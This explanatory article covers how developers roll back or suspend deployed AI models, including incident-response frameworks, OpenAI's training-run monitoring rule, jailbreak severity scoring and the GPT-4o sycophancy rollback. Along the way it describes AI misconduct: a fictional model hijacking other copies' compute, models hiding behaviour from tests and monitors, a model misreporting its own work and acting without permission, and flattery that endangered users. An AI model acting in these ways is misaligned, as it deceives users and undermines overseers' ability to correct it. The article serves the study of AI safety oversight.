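# Rolling back or suspending deployed AI models as a safety measure

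## What rolling back or suspending a model involves

Rolling back an AI model means replacing the current version with an earlier one. Suspending it means making it temporarily unavailable to some or all users. Developers and governments take these measures when a model already in use proves faulty or dangerous, much as a carmaker or regulator recalls a car. Unlike cars, however, most of the best-known models stay under their makers' control. These hosted models run on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and people access them over the internet, so one change on those computers can affect every user.

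In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. It rolled the update back within days, returning users to a slightly older version of the model. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in one evening, following an order from the US government, and people who used those models had to find something else.

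### The parts of a deployed service

A chatbot combines several pieces of software, only one of which is strictly the model. The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. In every conversation, the model also receives a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions in ordinary text. Safety classifiers, which are smaller models, check requests or answers and block harmful ones. Tools let the model search the web, run code or operate other programs. Routing software sends each request to a particular version of the model, and it can turn users away or limit how much they send.

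Changing what a model's weights encode takes further training, followed by testing to check whether the change broke anything else. A developer can change other parts of the system without retraining the model, for example by rewriting the system prompt, making a classifier stricter, disconnecting a tool, or sending requests elsewhere. Restoring an earlier set of weights also takes no training, so it is usually quicker than repairing the current ones, but the developer must have kept a snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model) and have the computers to run it.

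GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has safeguards in more than one of these places. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before the release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. The trained refusals are in the weights, so if somebody found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, OpenAI could not edit those refusals as it edits a system prompt. It could retrain the model, but in the meantime it would have to rely on the protections outside the weights.

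The parts also have to work with one another and with whatever customers have built on top, so even a safe older version can break a customer's product. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If a substitute model has a shorter window, every prompt above the new limit fails.

### Types of measure and who can take them

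A rollback requires an earlier version without the fault. If there is none, or if the problem lies with certain users or uses, the developer can instead restrict the model, keeping it available but limiting who may use it, for what, or with which abilities. OpenAI planned such a restriction for GPT-6 Astra from the outset, with narrower access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities than to the rest of the model.

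Suspension removes the model, or one of its features, temporarily. Permanent withdrawal removes it with no plan to bring it back, and can include destroying the weights. Users may be unable to tell the two apart at first, since the difference is whether anyone intends to restore the model and on what conditions. Suspension can also look much like a rollback to users, because a company that suspends its newest model will often send requests to a fallback model, an older or weaker one used when the preferred model is unavailable.

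The developer of a hosted model can carry out all of these measures itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a cloud company hosting the model may be able to remove it from use entirely, depending on its contract and technical permissions, but that only the developer can hold back particular features. The host matters most when the developer has lost control of the model. If a thief runs stolen weights on rented computers, the company renting out the computers may be the only party able to work out who is responsible and turn the model off.

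An app store can remove a chatbot's mobile app, which stops new downloads but leaves the website running. Regulators and courts mostly do not run models, hosting services or app stores themselves, so they order the developer, host or store to act. The order's effect depends on how much power they have over the recipient.

None of these measures can recall weights that a developer has published for download. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying an open-weight model, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their scheme for the same reason, calling the restrictions largely unenforceable for such models.

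### The idea of deployment corrections

That scheme, published in September 2023, is an early attempt to set out the full range of measures and a procedure for using them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, who worked at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found very little public work on what a developer should do after releasing a dangerous model. Research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on testing models before release, though the US standards agency, NIST, had some advice on deactivating AI systems that perform badly. The three borrowed their procedure from computer security, where incident response is an established practice.

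"Deployment Corrections: An Incident Response Framework for Frontier AI Models" defines a deployment correction as a measure that restricts access to a deployed model, for all or some of its users or functions. It sorts these measures into five groups.

| Kind of correction | Examples | What changes in the service |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking certain people or groups; admitting only an approved list | Access controls |
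| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on end users, or on applications built on the model | Routing and access controls |
| Limits on abilities or features | Filtering answers; shortening the context window; reducing autonomy; removing a dangerous ability | Classifiers and settings, or the weights if an ability has to go |
| Limits on uses | Banning high-stakes applications; cutting off tools; offering a narrower model | Terms of use and tools, or the weights for a narrower model |
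| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market; cutting the power; destroying it; barring its return until an independent review approves | Routing, hardware or the stored weights |

A developer could carry out some measures on the list in an afternoon, such as filtering answers or cutting off a tool. Others, such as removing a dangerous ability, amount to research. Removal takes further training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that one common method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without deleting the underlying ability. In an emergency, the developer has to rely on the quick measures while working on the slower ones.

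O'Brien and colleagues do not list rollback as a separate measure, but describe combining it with others. In one example, someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer restricts the model to an approved list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has dealt with the problem. O'Brien and colleagues also allow for taking earlier versions off the market along with the current one when it is unclear whether going back would help.

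Their procedure has four phases:

- **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets the triggers for action, settles who has authority to act, and arranges fallbacks with customers who could come to harm if the service stopped. Its contracts should say that it may restrict the model.
- **Monitoring.** It keeps testing the deployed model, scans requests and answers, and collects reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff then sort real incidents from approved tests and false alarms.
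- **Execution.** It alerts the authorities, judges how severe the incident is, and contains it, perhaps by closing one account or perhaps by closing the service. Only then does it turn to the underlying fault, which may take much longer.
- **Recovery.** It tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, decides whether to bring it back at all, tells customers, and looks into why its earlier checks missed the problem.

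In their most elaborate example, which is fictional, a company has released a model with internet access. A week later, between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests begin to return irrelevant answers, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. The company has set an automatic trigger to trip when 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers, because the rest go to other software. Even if everyone who saw one complained, the trigger would not trip until 30% of all answers were irrelevant.

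When it does trip, it closes the service to all but a short list of essential users. Those users keep getting stray answers, all about biology, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them.

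The culprit is the model itself. A user had asked one running copy to develop a universal antiviral, and to get more computing power, that copy had hijacked requests meant for other copies. The company decides to keep the model off and not to replace it with an earlier model until it knows whether the earlier ones could do the same. The story is not evidence about real models, because its authors made up the behaviour and the numbers. It does explain why they want authority settled beforehand and do not treat the previous version as safe by default.

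### Why some dangers appear only after release

O'Brien and colleagues think it is better to find dangerous faults before releasing a model, but they expect testing to miss some, so developers also need plans for correcting a model after release. Testing methods are young, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can test. Some failures occur only in the outside world, for example when a determined attacker targets the model or when it interacts with another system in an unforeseen way. Some harms build up slowly. A deceptive model might also recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended.

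Their other reason is that a model can become more dangerous after it has passed its tests. Users find new ways to prompt it, connect it to tools, or build it into agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a long task step by step. In another of their invented cases, a company raises the limit on how many prompts customers may send each hour. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now run without a break, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company returns to the old limit, with exceptions for customers such as emergency services. Restoring an older snapshot of the model would not have addressed the cause, which was the higher limit rather than a faulty update to the weights.

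In a companion paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) make the wider case for layered defences. They cite a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms, of which three failed or were of no use and only the last worked. They also found gaps in the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, including in monitoring and incident response after deployment. Laws have since replaced some voluntary commitments, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework describing how its safety practices correspond to Californian and European rules.

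A good emergency plan could also make companies careless. O'Brien and colleagues worried that competition would tempt developers to play down risks and release models early, relying too much on corrections afterwards. They also worried that companies might not use the plan. Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been out long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that a company would hesitate longer to pull a model built into thousands of products.

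### Holding back an unreleased model

A developer that finds a fault before launch can cancel the release. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026).

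GPT-6.1 Astra, which news reports said OpenAI had "scrapped" or "shelved", was a planned update that had not been released. Those words could also describe a withdrawal, but IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) made clear that the decision concerned only the update, and that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month. Nobody lost a service, so OpenAI had no customers to warn and no fallback to arrange. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra and discovered the same faults in use, the natural choice would have been to go back to GPT-6 Astra. But people would already have relied on the newer model's accounts of its own work, and rolling back would not have identified which of those accounts were false.

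A company that holds a model back may still release it later. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of its hacking abilities and told the White House the release would be late. The model came out in September with stronger safeguards. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company chose instead to focus on the safety of later models.

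A company may, however, already be using a model it has not released. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key role in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. The public had no access to the model, but OpenAI was running it and had to switch it off, so the case is closer to a shutdown than to a cancelled launch. When Jain explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, she likewise said she wanted development to be safe both inside the company and after release, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

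## Deciding when a deployed model must be pulled

Models in public use go wrong in small ways all the time, and a developer cannot suspend one over every complaint. It has to judge whether a fault is real and how much harm it does, usually in a hurry and with incomplete evidence. That evidence comes from several sources, each of which misses some kinds of fault.

### Warning signs and what they miss

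The most direct warning is a complaint from a user. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on its legal duties, lists support tickets and reporting forms among the ways the company learns of safety incidents, along with automated monitoring, warnings from staff, and messages from regulators or the press. But people are much less likely to complain about an answer that flatters them, or a false one they believe, than about one that annoys them or fails to work. The victim of a fraud that a model helped to write may not know that a model was involved.

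Usage metrics, such as how often people come back or press the thumbs-up button, cover far more conversations. But they measure whether people like the model, so a fault that people like raises them. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update after good results on these metrics, even though some of its testers had doubts.

New test results can change a developer's view of a model that nobody has altered. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, then still unreleased, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level. Tests cover only what the testers thought of, and OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later get more out of it.

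Monitoring software can check every conversation and raise an alarm within minutes, but it detects only the patterns its designers prepared it for. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker, or an advanced model, might learn to avoid it. Monitoring may also miss problems because it doesn't cover every use. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals.

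Outside researchers find faults that a developer's staff have overlooked, and they usually describe them well enough for others to reproduce. However, because they cannot see other people's conversations, they can show that a fault is possible but not how often it happens.

Actual harm is the most convincing sign that a model must be pulled, but it comes too late for the people harmed. It may also happen far from the service. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, investigative journalists uncover a campaign to destabilise a small country, and the company learns of it from the news.

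### Why rare faults escape testing

Suppose that a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A tester who reads one conversation, picked at random, has a 0.9999 chance of missing it. A tester who reads *n* of them has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of missing it every time. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the chance of missing it has to fall to 5%:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

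The usual shortcut for finding how many conversations a tester needs for about a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once is to divide 3 by the fault's rate. For a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, this gives 30,000. With 1,000 conversations the chance is only about 10%, and with 10,000 it is about 63%. If the fault doesn't appear in 30,000 conversations, it is probably rarer than 1 in 10,000, but it may still exist.

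A fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations is very likely to appear within 30,000 conversations, which a service with 10 million conversations a day handles in a little over four minutes. The fault would occur about 1,000 times on the first day, so the public will often encounter it before testers do.

The calculation also assumes that testers recognise the fault every time they see it. If they catch it only half the time, they need 60,000 conversations. The sample must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a model that the public has not tried yet.

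Testers can find a rare failure with far fewer conversations if they know which kind tends to produce it. If 1 conversation in 100 is with somebody in distress, and the model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 of those, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. But a tester who samples only conversations with distressed people needs about 300 to be likely to see a case. It is hard, though, to guess beforehand that distress matters.

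Checking every conversation automatically avoids the sampling problem but can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If 100 out of a million conversations have a fault, a monitor that catches 90% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will flag 90 faulty conversations and 9,999 good ones. Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real, and staff who have opened a few hundred false alarms may well stop looking carefully. O'Brien and colleagues discuss this problem, known as alert fatigue, and advise developers to adjust the monitoring rules after each false alarm and to handle alerts in order of likely impact.

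### What the developers have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks for managing severe risks. Much of their content is about whether to release a model, and they are vaguer about models already in use.

OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It began rewriting the framework after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

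Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, response teams investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". OpenAI does not explain there what would make action necessary, and it leaves the grading of incidents to an internal response plan. For models under the EU's AI Act, it promises to update its published risk report if the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined", for example by a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether an update is needed for its most capable models. But OpenAI could update a report and leave the model running. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but does not make clear whether it must withdraw a deployed model whose risks become unacceptable later.

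The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These thresholds determine which risks are in scope, but not when a model must be withdrawn. OpenAI also doesn't name the person who could order a withdrawal. It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more on deployment decisions.

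Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on "any downstream deployment or development plans". Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the same risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

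Under the policy, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, but no level of risk obliges it to pause. One threshold is at least partly measurable: a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. Crossing it calls for stronger safeguards and can require an outside review of the Risk Report, but it does not require withdrawing a model.

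The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", which the current version lacks. Anthropic explains its change of approach, introduced in a February 2026 rewrite, as a collective action problem in which the least careful companies set the pace if a careful one stops while others carry on. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that Anthropic's Risk Reports still largely depend on what the company chooses to report about itself.

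Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to a tripwire. The company sets "alert thresholds", partly from test results, to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level of ability. When a model reaches a threshold, staff assess it and draw up a response plan. But the framework gives no values for these thresholds, and they concern a model's abilities rather than any harm it has caused. After release, risk assessments and safeguards "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring". Important changes to a safety case, the company's structured argument that a model is safe enough, go to "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify.

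Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* allowed for putting deployment on hold if the available safeguards might not be enough. The passage on response plans in version 3.1 does not include this option. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judged the update an improvement overall but found its new governance section thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

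None of these three frameworks sets a measurable trigger for withdrawing a deployed model, and only Anthropic's names the officials who decide. All three are designed for catastrophes, so a fault like GPT-4o's flattery probably falls outside them, however many people it affects.

There is a reasonable case for loose wording. When Anthropic loosened its testing rules in 2024, it argued that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be too strict. But a trigger can be an event instead of a test score. In O'Brien and colleagues' example, it is the discovery that somebody has used the model to design a pathogen. Outsiders could later check whether that had happened and what the company did next, whereas they could hardly check whether the company had "strongly considered" something.

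### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has adopted a far more definite procedure for models that it is training and testing. It announced the procedure on 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and a two-week pause in part of its training.

Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30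 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, staff should stop the run if they are still arguing when the half hour is up, even if nobody has proved that anything is wrong. That is a much lower bar than in the frameworks for public models, where somebody has to conclude that action is necessary.

The rule is looser than it may sound, because the 30 minutes for the alert is a target and the clock starts when the monitoring system notices the activity, which could be well after it began. If both half hours run out, the model has had an hour since then, and people still have to stop it. By November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), so nearly all of that hour is spent noticing and judging the activity. OpenAI has removed the need for human judgement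 in one case by stopping the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

The monitoring applies to models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. It covers evaluations with tools and all reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. For Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use with tools. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

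Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI announced the rule, so a pause would have interrupted the company's research but not customers' work. A false alarm on a public model could cut off millions of people, which may be why OpenAI did not announce the same default for public models.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Jailbreak reports are hard to judge because jailbreaks differ so much in what they unlock. Anthropic sets the safety classifiers on Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Some jailbreaks get only these probably harmless requests past a classifier. Others unlock one harmful task, and the worst, which Anthropic calls universal, unlock a whole class of harmful tasks.

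The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a jailbreak report. When the government lifted the order on 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Developers did not know which findings to deal with first, and governments did not know when to act. Anthropic had begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria.

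Two invented cases illustrate the factors that bear on whether to pull a model. In the first, somebody posts a paragraph on a popular forum that gets a model to list the known flaws in one old brand of router. It works on the first try, but weaker models will produce the same list without any trick. In the second, a research team spends three weeks on a long series of prompts that works about once in 50 attempts, and tells only the developer. When it works, the model attacks many kinds of industrial control software and greatly speeds up even an expert's work.

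| Criterion | What it measures | Router prompt | Industrial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Low | High |
| Breadth | How many different attacks the same technique unlocks | Low | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | High | Low |
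| Discoverability | How easily somebody else can get hold of the technique | High | Low |

Both cases total 8 if low scores 1 point and high scores 3. Yet the router prompt hardly matters, since anyone can get the same help elsewhere, while the industrial method could be disastrous if a patient and well-funded attacker used it. A useful scale would have to give capability gain much more weight, or treat it as a condition that a jailbreak must meet before the other scores count. Anthropic's June outline contained no points, weights or cut-offs, but the company described the scheme as a work in progress and promised more details soon.

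Scores can also go out of date. If a member of the research team leaked the industrial method, its discoverability would quickly go from low to high, and someone would have to notice the leak and rescore the method.

Anthropic promised to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it had confirmed that a jailbreak belonged to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. This is not a promise to suspend the model, because a stricter classifier would count as a mitigation. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

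### Weighing the harm against the cost of suspension

Severity is only part of the decision, because suspending a model also hurts people. A simple rule puts the two sides together. Suspend the model if

*p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *H* is the extra harm per day the faulty model would cause compared with its fallback, and *C* is the daily loss from suspending the model, including inconvenience to users.

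Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and its developer suspects a fault in 1 of every 10,000, or 1,000 a day. The fallback model would have the same fault in 100 conversations a day. If the fault is real and each faulty conversation does $500 of harm on average, the newer model does an extra 900 × $500 = $450,000 of harm a day. Suppose also that the fallback is slightly worse at everything else, which costs users 2 cents a conversation, or $200,000 a day. The developer should then suspend the newer model if the fault is more than about 44% likely to be real (200,000 ÷ 450,000), and otherwise leave it on.

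The decision depends heavily on whether a fallback is available. Without one, suspension would prevent all $500,000 of daily harm, but users would lose the whole service. If that loss cost them 20 cents a conversation, the total would be $2 million a day, and suspension would not be justified under the rule even if the fault were certain.

A narrower measure may be better than both options. Suppose most of the bad answers are about medicines, and blocking questions on that topic would remove $360,000 of the extra harm at a cost of $20,000 a day. The block is worth imposing once the fault is about 6% likely. A developer that considers only full suspension would wait much longer than necessary to act.

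The rule works tolerably well for frequent, moderate harms that can be put right, but poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a real fault would also have a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of contributing to a catastrophe costing $50 billion. That adds $500,000 to the expected daily harm, and the probability of a real fault needed to justify suspension falls from 44% to 21%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the required probability drops below 4%. The decision may depend on which of those two chances is right, and nobody could tell in the first hours of an incident. Putting a price on deaths also hides the fact that they are irreversible, unlike a suspension.

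The rule also treats each day as a separate decision and so leaves out the value of learning more. In the original example, the fault is 30% likely to be real and the repair will take ten days. Leaving the model on throughout has an expected harm of $1.35 million, and suspending it throughout costs $2 million. But if one day of testing would settle whether the fault is real, the developer could leave the model on for that day and suspend it for the other nine only if it is. The expected cost is then $135,000 + 0.3 × 9 × $200,000 = $675,000, half that of the better of the other two plans. If the fault might cause a catastrophe, it could be wiser to suspend first and test afterwards, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for training runs. O'Brien and colleagues mention another reason to wait, which is that security staff sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to find out who they are and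 what they want.

The decision also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose the developer in the example would lose $150,000 a day in revenue by suspending the model, and pays for only a tenth of the extra harm, or $45,000 a day, through lawsuits and departing customers. It would save money by leaving the model on even if it were certain of the fault. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to face financial, legal and reputational pressures of this sort, and to worry that a competitor will keep its own model running and take their customers.

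One possible remedy is to give more people the power to suspend a model. Any worker on Toyota's production line could halt it by pulling the Andon cord, and Amazon similarly lets customer support agents pull a product from sale after reports of defects. In the Covid-19 vaccine trials, a company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill, before anybody knew whether the vaccine had caused the illness. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its advice. The process was cumbersome. Before it could carry on with one trial, AstraZeneca had to get permission from the regulators of five countries, among them Japan and the UK.

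## Reverting a faulty update: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o is unusually well documented. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May (2025). Later that year, the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It largely matches OpenAI's account but is less flattering about what staff knew before the launch and about the version OpenAI restored.

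### How the update learned to flatter

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers took a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it on examples of ideal answers. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers, several reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores depended on things like whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it.

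The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Somebody asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer scores higher when

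0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*

which works out as *w* > 0.375. Suppose that two separate changes each add 0.2 to *w*, starting from zero. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins. With both, *w* is 0.4 and training starts to favour flattery, although an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also saw that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

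### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

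This result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also counted the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. There was also some reason to doubt that more frequent use was a good sign. In a study that OpenAI had begun with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the previous autumn, the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The study did not show that heavy use had harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to chatbots more often.

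The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and their results generally looked good too. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, but a flattering model can harm people who ask honest questions. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

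The launch review did not specifically measure sycophancy, although the Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. A basic test is easy to make by asking each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the answer changes to match the opinion. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a 2023 Anthropic study of 266 common misconceptions, in which models trained to predict human preferences often rated a convincing sycophantic answer above a more accurate one. Automated scoring can therefore have the same weakness as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

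OpenAI had one warning from what it calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a model at length before launch. Some of them felt that HH was slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said it had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but then OpenAI had a problem with its internal reporting as well as its tests.

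The company went ahead because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and it later admitted that this was the wrong call. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the longer post, outside software developer Willison (2025) considered the decision to trust the metrics over the vibe checks the biggest miss. Georgetown Law puts more emphasis on OpenAI's cuts to its safety staff and testing time over the previous year. The cuts may have mattered, but more time on the same tests would probably not have caught this fault, because none of them was designed to detect it.

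### From release to rollback

Users began complaining almost at once. ChatGPT told one user that the idea of a soggy cereal café "has potential". In a Reddit post cited by VentureBeat (2025), it called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000. When a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some of these users were pretending, to test the model. Their screenshots showed that the fault was real and easy to trigger, but not how often it occurred in ordinary conversations.

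OpenAI's longer post gives the main dates. Further details come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The Decoder (2025), and Sam Altman's posts, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) and in Fortune.

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete. Altman announces better "intelligence and personality", and complaints begin. |
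| Saturday 26 April | OpenAI monitors usage and feedback. Altman has by now conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to revert the update. Late that night it changes the system prompt. |
| Monday 28 April | Staff meet in an improvised war room to find the cause. The full rollback begins, at night according to Altman. |
| Tuesday 29 April | By the afternoon all free users have the older version, and Altman hopes to finish with paying users later in the day. OpenAI publishes its first explanation. |

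OpenAI made its first correction about two days after the release ended and completed the rollback after about four. It spent most of that time deciding whether the complaints were serious enough to act on.

OpenAI released the update to all users in only about a day, then monitored it for two days. If it had paused at 5% of users and monitored them over the weekend, the faulty version would have reached at most about 25 million of its 500 million weekly users. The company's metrics might still have looked good, as they had in the A/B tests, but 25 million people would very likely have included enough vocal critics to alert OpenAI to the problem.

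### Why OpenAI changed the prompt first

OpenAI could change the system prompt on Sunday night without loading another model onto its computers, because it only had to send different text to the same weights. The original prompt was also part of the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI quoted by Georgetown Law, said the update had launched with a system message "that had unintended behavior effects".

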